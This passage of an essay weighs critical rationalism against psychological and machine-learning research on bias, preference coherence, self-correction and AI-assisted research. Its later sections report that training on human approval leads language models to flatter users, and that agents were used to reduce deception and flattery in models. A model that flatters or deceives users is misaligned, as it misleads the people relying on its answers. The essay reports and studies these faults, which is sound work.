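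Deutsch grants in a footnote that larger populations speed up progress, but he denies that population has ever been the biggest factor. His example is ancient Athens, which produced far more new ideas than the rest of the world with far fewer people. The archaeological evidence is mixed. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found in 2010 that, among ten societies in Oceania, the larger ones had more kinds of fishing tools. But Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that population size doesn't explain past changes in cultural complexity, and that models linking the two depend on doubtful assumptions about how people learn.

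The two explanations are compatible, and Henrich's formula shows how they might combine. If a culture punishes experiments, its learners' results will vary less, which lowers β. Halving β for the simple craft raises the number of learners required from about 620 to about 675,000. But a culture that drills its children strictly may also make them copy more accurately, which lowers α. If both are halved, the threshold is unchanged. If both are close to zero, skill hardly changes at any population size, as in Deutsch's static society.

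Tasmania's losses support Henrich's view, because isolation alone could have caused them and nobody has shown that Tasmanians became more hostile to new ideas. Athens is weak evidence for Deutsch's view, since it is only one city. Deutsch's claim that prehistoric parents trained children to dread trying anything new remains a guess, because nobody can observe how those parents treated a child who did.

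A population of AGIs could be as large as its hardware allowed, but that would not necessarily solve Henrich's problem, because his formula counts learners whose results vary independently. A million copies of one program, with the same starting ideas and experiences, might all make the same attempt and fail in the same way, in which case they would count as roughly one learner.

### Whether AGIs would form a static culture

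Deutsch doesn't think an AGI is likely to cripple its own thinking. He sees no reason why an AGI raised in a society of mostly decent citizens, without what the poet William Blake called "mind-forg'd manacles", would generally impose such manacles on itself. He does warn about another way of making AGIs, in which engineers would let a population of simpler, ape-like AIs evolve in a virtual world until some began to think. He says nobody knows how to do this without causing vast suffering, or how to prevent the result from being a static culture like the one he believes our ancestors had.

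*The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence* is less optimistic. It predicts that AGIs raised among people will pick up their anti-rational memes. This is more plausible than Deutsch's picture of an upbringing free of such memes, because a decent society can still contain many ideas that people are afraid to question, and parents who hold such ideas usually can't identify them.

Deutsch also objects to training an AGI by reward and punishment, because an AGI, unlike a chess program, has to be able to find better goals. He thinks that if external rewards dominated its decisions, it would learn to seek the reward and stop asking whether the goal was good, much as children in a static culture learn to conform. He even expects that testing an AGI while making it could be harmful.

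This goes too far, because a test that shows a mind where it went wrong is a form of criticism. The doctor in the screening example needed the hospital's records to discover her mistake, and an AGI will sometimes need results it did not choose to look at. Deutsch's objection is stronger against tests that reward a particular answer whether or not the AGI understands it.

### Bringing up an AI by persuasion

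The proposed alternative comes from Taking Children Seriously, a movement that Deutsch helped start in the 1990s with the writer Sarah Fitz-Claridge. Its followers hold that parents should never make children do things against their will. Instead, parents should try to persuade a child with reasons, and accept that the child may be right. *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence* recommends treating AIs the same way. It warns that pressure damages a child's thinking and can teach the child to disrespect reason, and it expects pressure to harm AIs in the same way.

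Deutsch takes this dislike of authority further than most people would. According to the essay *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, he doesn't teach at his university because teaching implies authority over students, and he refuses to give advice.

Part of the argument for persuasion is that nobody can load knowledge into an AI. On the critical rationalists' view, a student has to recreate each idea by her own guesswork. This may be true of inserting a single idea into a mind that already has many others, since the new idea has to fit with them, but it can't be true of copying a whole mind. If one AGI has learned chemistry, an exact copy of it will know chemistry too, without having been persuaded. Deutsch himself discusses AGIs that make running copies of themselves. An AGI could also pass on its mistakes and fears exactly, without any oppression.

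No controlled study seems to have compared children raised entirely by persuasion with other children, though such evidence would help. The study would be hard to run because parents who chose this method would differ from other parents in many ways. Persuasion also relies on the listener's judgement. A parent can persuade a child of false beliefs without any coercion, and a child who is free to reject a lesson in probability may do so for a bad reason.

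### How much intelligence protects people from bias

Psychologists know more about whether intelligence protects people from bias. In seven studies published in 2008, Stanovich and Richard West compared American university students' susceptibility to various biases with their scores on the SAT, a college admission test. Students with high scores were as likely as the others to show the anchoring bias, to stick with a bad plan because they had already paid for it, and to choose differently when the same options were worded differently.

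In a further experiment, the higher-scoring students did avoid some errors more often:

- **Denominator neglect.** People win a prize by drawing a black marble, from either a tray with 1 black marble in 10 or a tray with 8 in 100. Some choose the second tray because it has more black marbles, although it gives them an 8% chance instead of 10%.
- **Probability matching.** If a light is red 70% of the time, the best policy is to predict red every time. People who predict red only 70% of the time are right on 58% of trials.
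- **Belief bias.** Many people accept the argument "all living things need water; roses need water; so roses are living things" because its conclusion is true, although the reasoning is invalid.
- **Matching bias.** Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Most people check the A and the 4, which match the words of the rule. They should check the A and the 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break it.

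Stanovich and West explain the difference by what it takes to avoid an error. A person has to know the relevant rule, notice that it applies, and hold back her first answer while she works out a better one. Intelligence helps mostly with the last of these. In the marble problem, she can see both trays and compare them. In a typical anchoring experiment, each person sees only one starting number, so she has no sign that a different number would have changed her answer.

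The most worrying result for critical rationalists concerns myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence by whether it favours one's own side. Some of Stanovich and West's American students read that a certain German car was eight times as likely as an ordinary family car to kill people in another car. About 78% thought the United States should ban it. Of those who read the same figures about an American car, the Ford Explorer, about 51% thought Germany should ban it. The gap was about as large among students with high SAT scores. In a 2013 review, Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak concluded that this bias has very little relation to intelligence, across many tests.

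Clever people are no better than others at seeing their own biases. In 2012, West, Meserve and Stanovich described several biases to students, 482 of them in the first of two studies, and asked how prone to each one they and other students were. Most thought they were less biased than others, and the gap was, if anything, slightly larger among those with higher cognitive ability. They might have been right about themselves, but the researchers also measured the biases directly and found that people without this blind spot were no better at avoiding them.

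These studies may understate the effect of intelligence, because university students vary less in ability than people in general, which tends to weaken correlations. In 2016, Stanovich, West and Toplak combined many tasks into one long test of rational thinking, and total scores correlated strongly with cognitive ability, at about 0.7. The test contains many problems on probability and logic, and able people have probably learned more about both. So a highly intelligent AGI would probably do well at problems it recognised as problems, but it might still favour its own side when nothing prompted it to check.

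### Missing rules and harmful ones

The gynaecologists who couldn't answer the screening question had what Stanovich calls a mindware gap. "Mindware" is the psychologist David Perkins's term for what a person has learned about how to reason. Stanovich adds that mindware can be contaminated, so that a person reasons badly because of something he has learned. His example is Albania in the 1990s, where investors put the equivalent of about half of the country's annual output into pyramid schemes. Many of them were intelligent and had taken the trouble to learn how the schemes supposedly worked. Contaminated mindware can include anti-rational memes, and Stanovich advises people not to adopt any belief that resists evaluation.

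Education can clearly fill gaps in people's reasoning. In 1988 Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Richard Nisbett reported that American graduate students in psychology and medicine became much better at statistical reasoning about everyday problems. Chemistry students, who were no less intelligent but had less use for such reasoning, didn't improve.

Short training can also reduce some biases. Carey Morewedge and colleagues (2015) gave people either a computer game or a video about three biases. These included the bias blind spot and confirmation bias, which is similar to myside bias, in one experiment, and anchoring in another. The games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months later, while the videos reduced it by about 19% at both times. The games did better, probably because they let people practise and gave them feedback on their own errors.

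Participants in such a study may remember the lesson only because the test reminds them of it. Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge tested this in 2019 with 290 graduate students, who worked on a business case based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Some received the training before the case and some afterwards, and nobody told them that the case was related to bias. Those trained beforehand were 29% less likely to choose the worse option, which the evidence seemed to support only if they didn't look for evidence against it. This is encouraging, but most of the bias remained, and we can't tell from one case how far the benefit extends.

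An engineer could give an AGI a missing rule more easily than a teacher can give one to a student, and every later copy would have it. A harmful rule could be harder to replace, as with the doctor whose distrust of statistics made her reject the evidence against it.

### Whether criticism helps only a mind that can already judge it

A commenter on curi's post objected that criticism finds good ideas only if the critics are already good. A mind that can't tell good criticism from bad will gain nothing by listening to both. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of this objection from Joseph Agassi, another student of Popper's. Religious scholars have criticised each other's readings of sacred texts for centuries, within certain bounds, without becoming especially rational. If any critical discussion makes people critical rationalists, the term means very little, so Agassi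 wants a way to distinguish effective from ineffective criticism.

A simple model shows how much judgement a mind needs. Suppose it has an opinion on a yes-or-no question and critics keep challenging the opinion. Each challenge changes its mind with probability a if the opinion is false and probability b if it is true. In the long run, the mind will be right a fraction a/(a + b) of the time.

| Chance of changing its mind when wrong | Chance of changing its mind when right | How often it is right in the long run |
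|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 10% | 75% |
| 3% | 1% | 75% |
| 10% | 30% | 25% |

The mind in the first row is completely open to criticism, but criticism leaves it no more accurate than a coin toss. The minds in the second and third rows end up equally accurate, although the stubborn one takes about ten times as long. The mind in the last row finds bad arguments more convincing than good ones, so if it started with a true opinion, it would be better off without criticism. The objection is therefore right that criticism requires some ability to judge it, but the ability can be slight, as long as the mind finds sound criticism more persuasive than unsound criticism.

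People seem to meet this requirement on some problems that they can't solve alone. In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the four-card problem to American students. Only 9% of those who worked alone chose the right cards, but about 75% of groups of five or six did. If groups had succeeded only when a member already had the right answer, at most about 43% would have done so. Discussion must therefore have led some groups to an answer that nobody had at the start. Most of the students could recognise a good argument for the solution even though they couldn't find it by themselves.

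The card problem has a clear answer, and nobody's pride or loyalty depends on it. When a group's members all favour the same side, as with the German car, they may find the same bad arguments convincing, and more discussion could make them more certain. Popper's institutions help by letting people with different loyalties take part. A group of AGIs would also need members that didn't share one another's mistakes.

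A mind can also use criticism to improve its judgement of later criticism. Before their training session, many of Gigerenzer's gynaecologists might have rejected a colleague's correct claim that a positive test meant only a 9% chance of cancer. Afterwards, most could have checked it. But they could follow the lesson only because they already understood counting and were willing to be taught. An AGI would need enough judgement at the start to prefer a good lesson to a bad one, and no teacher could later give it that judgement by argument.

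## How rational training has made present AI systems

Engineers can't argue an AI into its first standards of judgement, so they train it. A large language model starts as a neural network that learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. Engineers then adjust it by rewarding some of its outputs, such as answers that people like or answers that a computer can check, like solutions to maths problems. Models trained heavily on checkable answers usually write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers call them reasoning models.

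*We Shouldn’t Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational* argues that nothing in learning to predict text directly promotes rationality. A model that learns chess from records of games earns the same reward for predicting a losing move as a winning one. A model that seems rational is emulating rational people in its data, and it may start to emulate something else, as when Microsoft's Bing chatbot responded angrily to a user. A commenter replied that a model may have to do some reasoning itself to predict the conclusions of people who don't show their working. The post came before reasoning models, whose reward depends on being right.

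### What competence implies about knowledge

A system that becomes good at many long tasks must have learned something true about the world, whatever its training method. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this claim for environments with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the rules never change. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to carry out a series of repairs or to find an engineer and report the fault. An agent counts as competent if, for every goal with up to n sub-goals in sequence, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

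The proof shows how to recover an agent's knowledge from its choices. Suppose a sticky door opens on 30% of pushes. An experimenter tells a robot to press a red or blue button and then push the door a hundred times. The robot succeeds if it presses red and the door opens at most k times, or if it presses blue and the door opens more than k times. A perfect agent will press blue when k is below 30 and red when k is 30 or more, so the experimenter can work out the 30% by varying k and watching the robot's choices, without looking inside it.

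For an imperfect agent, the experimenter's estimate P̂ of a probability P satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an event has a probability of 0.3, an agent that achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate on goals with 101 sub-goals must have a model that estimates that probability to within about 0.07. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible rate, but on goals with 10,001 sub-goals, must have a model accurate to within about 0.02. But if the event is rare, with a probability of 0.001, the limit on the first agent's error is almost 0.005, so the agent could be competent and still treat the event as impossible.

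Competence is therefore a better reason than coherence to expect an AGI to have accurate beliefs. A coherent AGI can be certain that it will never rain in London again, but it would be bad at running a London farm. Richens and colleagues don't assume that the agent obeys any axioms of rational choice, and they note that current agents don't obey them. They contrast their result with Leonard Savage's theorem, which derives beliefs and a utility function from an agent's preferences. Researchers may be able to fit beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing.

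The theorem has limits. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can be optimal without any model of its environment. An agent that fails completely at even one goal has a δ of 1, and the formula then guarantees nothing. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, all the trained agents failed completely at some goals, but the researchers could still recover a model that was accurate on average. The original proof also assumes that the agent sees its whole environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, though the estimate is less accurate for agents that act at random.

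The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan, or that it can report what the model contains. The robot at the door might choose its buttons perfectly and still wrongly answer "about half the time" if asked how often the door opens.

### Whether their preferences are coherent

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them by answering only "A" or "B". They asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers.

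The larger models had more consistent preferences. Among the largest, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, like the academic's preferences among her three contracts. A model that answered by tossing coins would form a cycle 25% of the time. The researchers then gave each outcome x an average utility μ_x and a variance σ_x², and fitted these numbers to the model's choices with the formula

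P(model chooses x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is one unit better on average than y and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The formula fitted larger models better. Their utilities for gambles were also closer to the expected utilities of the prizes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms require.

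Larger models did not come closer to every norm. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various sums delayed by up to five years. As models grew, hyperbolic discounting fitted their choices better, and the constant discount rate used by economists fitted them worse. The researchers emphasise that hyperbolic discounting gives the distant future considerable weight. But it can also make an agent change its mind as a reward approaches.

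Coherent preferences can also be bad. OpenAI's GPT-4o made choices that implied it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life, a preference its developers presumably never intended.

This last result depends partly on how the researchers asked the question. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that the main findings did not replicate when a model could also say that it had no preference. They also gave 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five models, including GPT-4o. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

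Saying that it values all lives equally doesn't make a model incoherent, because indifference also satisfies the axioms. So the failure to replicate doesn't refute the claim that larger models are more coherent, but it does suggest that forcing a choice can create a ranking the model would not otherwise express. Thornley made a similar point about the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, where the owner's choice might not reveal a preference. Mazeika and colleagues treat larger models' greater decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but a test that allows only "A" or "B" doesn't reliably distinguish a preference from a gap in preferences.

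*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) notes that this sort of coherence survives rephrasing and translation into seven languages, but argues that the context of deployment reshapes a model's preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a single model may contain several rankings and use different ones at different times. Each ranking could be consistent while the combined answers form a cycle, like the votes of Alice, Bob and Carol on the company board.

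*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests models' preferences by examining their numerical judgements of offers that combine an item with a price. If the judgements reflected one stable utility in dollars, each item would have a fixed value, and an offer would be worth that value minus the price. The paper concludes that the judgements are not self-consistent. A model could therefore rank outcomes fairly consistently and still be an unreliable guide to how much more one is worth than another.

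### Whether their preferences affect what they do

A model that really prefers an outcome and is instrumentally rational should work harder to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They first ranked each model's preferences among religions, animals, countries and policies. The rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing, which confirms that models' choices can be very orderly.

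The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. The prompt said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome. For each task, the model wrote one piece to win an outcome it ranked high and another to win an outcome it ranked low. Three other models judged the pieces without knowing which was which.

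| Change to the prompt | How often judges preferred the piece written with it |
|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome as the prize instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An added appeal for a great effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause as the prize instead of no cause | 40.5% |

The figure of 51.2% is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since an appeal for effort improved their work. The prize could also affect their work, since they wrote worse for a harmful cause. Zhou and Ackerman found that high-ranked prizes did no better than no prize at all. This counts against the explanation that the models tried equally hard for high- and low-ranked prizes because even low-ranked ones were often good, such as saving lives in a less favoured country.

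Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time when answering freely, for example when asked which painting they would save from a fire, but these answers are still only stated preferences. The evidence so far suggests that training has made models' stated preferences fairly coherent without making models pursue them in their other work.

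### Systematic and random errors

Random errors need a different remedy from biases. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is of each kind. They use the formula

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a bias of 4 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 16. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same error, but all of it comes from variance, because its average answer is right. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. This measure has little to do with coherence in the sense of consistent beliefs or preferences.

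They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The models' errors were more random on questions they reasoned about for longer. Harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were more random.

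*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* objects that long reasoning and random error may go together because of the questions asked. A short argument may be able to justify only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one can make more of them look plausible. The experiment establishes that the two go together but not why, because it can't rule out this explanation.

The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. The random share of their error was smaller on easy questions but tended to be larger on the hardest ones, though that second trend was noisy. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that in most of the experiments larger models were either as random as smaller ones or less random.

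That post also criticises the measure. A very accurate model with a bias of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001 would count as almost completely incoherent, while a broken model that gave the same answer to everything would count as coherent. Someone replying for the researchers agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name for consistency between attempts. But Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, defended the approach because he expects measured trends to be better than thought experiments at predicting how superintelligent systems will behave. The measure is useful for choosing a remedy, but the share of error that is random doesn't show how rational a system is unless we also know how large the error is.

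Averaging several attempts reduces random error. If a model has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 12, its error is 16. Averaging four independent attempts cuts the variance to 3 and the error to 7, but no number of attempts can bring the error below 4. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern with o4-mini, averaging up to 32 attempts. An agent that acts in the world often can't use this method, because it can't undo its first attempt and try again.

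### Which human biases have shrunk and which remain

Training has almost eliminated some human errors from some language models. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In 2023 Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski reported that language models made more errors of this kind as they grew, until the versions behind ChatGPT largely stopped making them. Training on checkable answers should help with such puzzles, because they have definite answers.

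Belief bias has been more persistent. Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models have it, as people do. Simon Malberg and colleagues later ran 30,000 tests for 30 biases on 20 models and found each bias in at least some models.

Anchoring also persists. Jiaxu Lou and Yifan Sun found in 2024 that telling models to ignore a misleading number, or to reason step by step, was not enough to remove its influence. Yiming Huang and colleagues reported in 2025 that reasoning helped somewhat. Intelligence doesn't protect people much against anchoring either, and a reasoning model may have the same difficulty detecting it. But an engineer could check for it by asking the question again without the anchor and comparing the answers.

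Language models' judgements often violate the axioms of probability. In 2024 Jian-Qiao Zhu and Griffiths asked models for the probabilities of related events and found that the answers were inconsistent with one another in much the same ways as people's are. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Linlu Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested how models revise their beliefs by having them recommend flights to a user over five rounds and showing them which flight the user chose each time. An ideal Bayesian would keep learning about the user's tastes, but most of the models hardly improved after the first round.

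Qiu and colleagues then trained models to copy the recommendations of a Bayesian program. The models improved at this task and also at recommending hotels and products, which they had not practised. The Bayesian program often made wrong recommendations in the early rounds, but copying it worked better than copying a program that always recommended what the user wanted. The models had apparently learned something about how to revise beliefs, not only which answers were right. This is the best evidence here that engineers can train a norm of rationality into a model, though only for a narrow kind of problem.

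Some biases seem to come from the training itself. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported in 2025 that, unlike people, most models tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas. A model might therefore advise against an action when a user asked whether to take it, and advise against refraining when the user asked whether to refrain. The researchers compared models before and after the later stages of training and traced this bias to the adjustments that turn a model into a chatbot.

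Training on people's approval has a similar effect. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues showed in 2023 that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one, so a model trained on their ratings will learn to flatter. Myra Cheng and colleagues found in 2025 that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than humans did. This resembles myside bias, except that the model favours the user's side.

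Reasoning models have at least one bias of their own. In 2025 Qian Wang and colleagues asked models to judge other models' answers. The reasoning models resisted misleading cues better than ordinary models on factual questions, but they were still biased and tended to favour options that came later in a list. They also found an answer more convincing when it included phrases such as "wait, let me think", whether or not any useful thought followed. These studies mostly tested models from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better. But a plausible explanation for the pattern is that training removes errors that lower the reward and leaves or even encourages the others.

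### Whether models can find their own mistakes

A model that could spot its own errors might correct biases left by its training. In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues found that models of the time could not reliably do so without outside help. GPT-4 answered 95.5% of a set of school maths problems correctly. When the researchers told it to review its answers and correct any mistakes, its score fell to 91.5%, and to 89% after a second review. Researchers who had earlier reported successful self-correction had often used the correct answers to tell the model when to stop, but a model working alone would not have those answers.

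Training on checkable answers has since changed this. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model, R1-Zero, that learned mainly from rewards for correct final answers. Its score on a difficult maths competition rose from 15.6% to 71% during training. Its reasoning grew longer, and it began to recheck its steps and try other methods, although nobody had shown it examples of this.

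Ordinary models may have had more of this ability than they used. In 2025, Ken Tsui tested 14 of them by placing an error either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier text. On average, the models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own text that they could correct in a user's message. Adding the word "Wait" prevented most of these failures. Tsui suggests that models learn from polished human writing, which seldom shows people correcting themselves, whereas training that rewards right answers teaches models to do so.

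A reasoning model benefits from reviewing its work mainly when something exposes the mistake, such as a sum that doesn't add up. An answer distorted by anchoring may contain no such sign. Researchers have trained and tested self-correction mostly on maths and programming, where a checker can supply the reward, so its success there is weak evidence that models will correct their moral advice or their judgements of people.

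Debate among models has so far helped less than one might hope. Huang and colleagues compared debate among three copies of a model to a simple vote among separate attempts. When each method used nine answers in total, debate scored 83% on school maths and voting scored 88.2%. Hyeong Kyu Choi, Xiaojin Zhu and Sharon Li concluded in 2025 that most of the gains credited to debate came from voting. They also proved that, under their assumptions, debate alone doesn't raise the expected chance that an agent is right, since changes towards the right answer and changes away from it cancel out on average.

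Voting has the same weakness as averaging. If a model is right on 60% of its attempts, a majority of five independent attempts will be right about 68% of the time. But if it is right on only 40%, and its other attempts all give the same wrong answer, the majority will be right only 32% of the time. Copies of one model are likely to share such errors.

Debate is more useful when the judge knows less than the debaters. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, two models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who had not read the story chose between them. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. Weaker models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. One debater had been assigned the correct answer, so the debate only had to help the judge recognise it, not discover it. Moshman and Geil's students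 helped each other with the four cards in much the same way.

### What AI researchers can do when nobody can check the answer

Research tests several parts of rationality together, because a researcher has to choose questions, invent explanations and notice her own mistakes. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

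Two papers are a small sample, and authors may undervalue an approach that differs from their own. But they know their question better than any outside reviewer, and would quickly notice if an agent had answered an easier one.

Agents do much better when a test defines success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents designed training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, including deception and flattery. Public tests for these behaviours already existed, so the agents could measure their progress. Their best methods also worked on a test they had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods from 28 experienced human researchers did worse, and giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because each person had at most eight hours and only one attempt.

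AI agents can already correct some of the faults that training puts into models, such as a bias towards flattery, provided somebody has identified the fault and built a good test for it. Without such a test, agents may produce convincing work that is wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that some research tasks are hard to supervise, and that people and agents may both overlook the same systematic errors. Both would then be confident in a false result, even if no agent had tried to deceive anyone.

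Critical rationalists would say that neither the biases nor the successes of present AI systems are evidence about AGI, because these systems don't think. Deutsch would put agents that improve a score in the same class as chess programs, and he would expect them to fail on open questions. If he is right, an AGI will need a different kind of program.

A simpler explanation also fits the results. Engineers can easily reward code that works, but they have no quick way to reward a good choice of question or a deep explanation, so models have had less training in both. If agents trained by similar methods begin to answer open questions to the satisfaction of the people who posed them, it will be hard to argue that such training can't produce thought. If they keep failing while their engineering improves, Deutsch's view will look more plausible. Whichever explanation is right, agents that can do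 all the engineering for a research paper still can't be relied on to judge whether they have answered its question.
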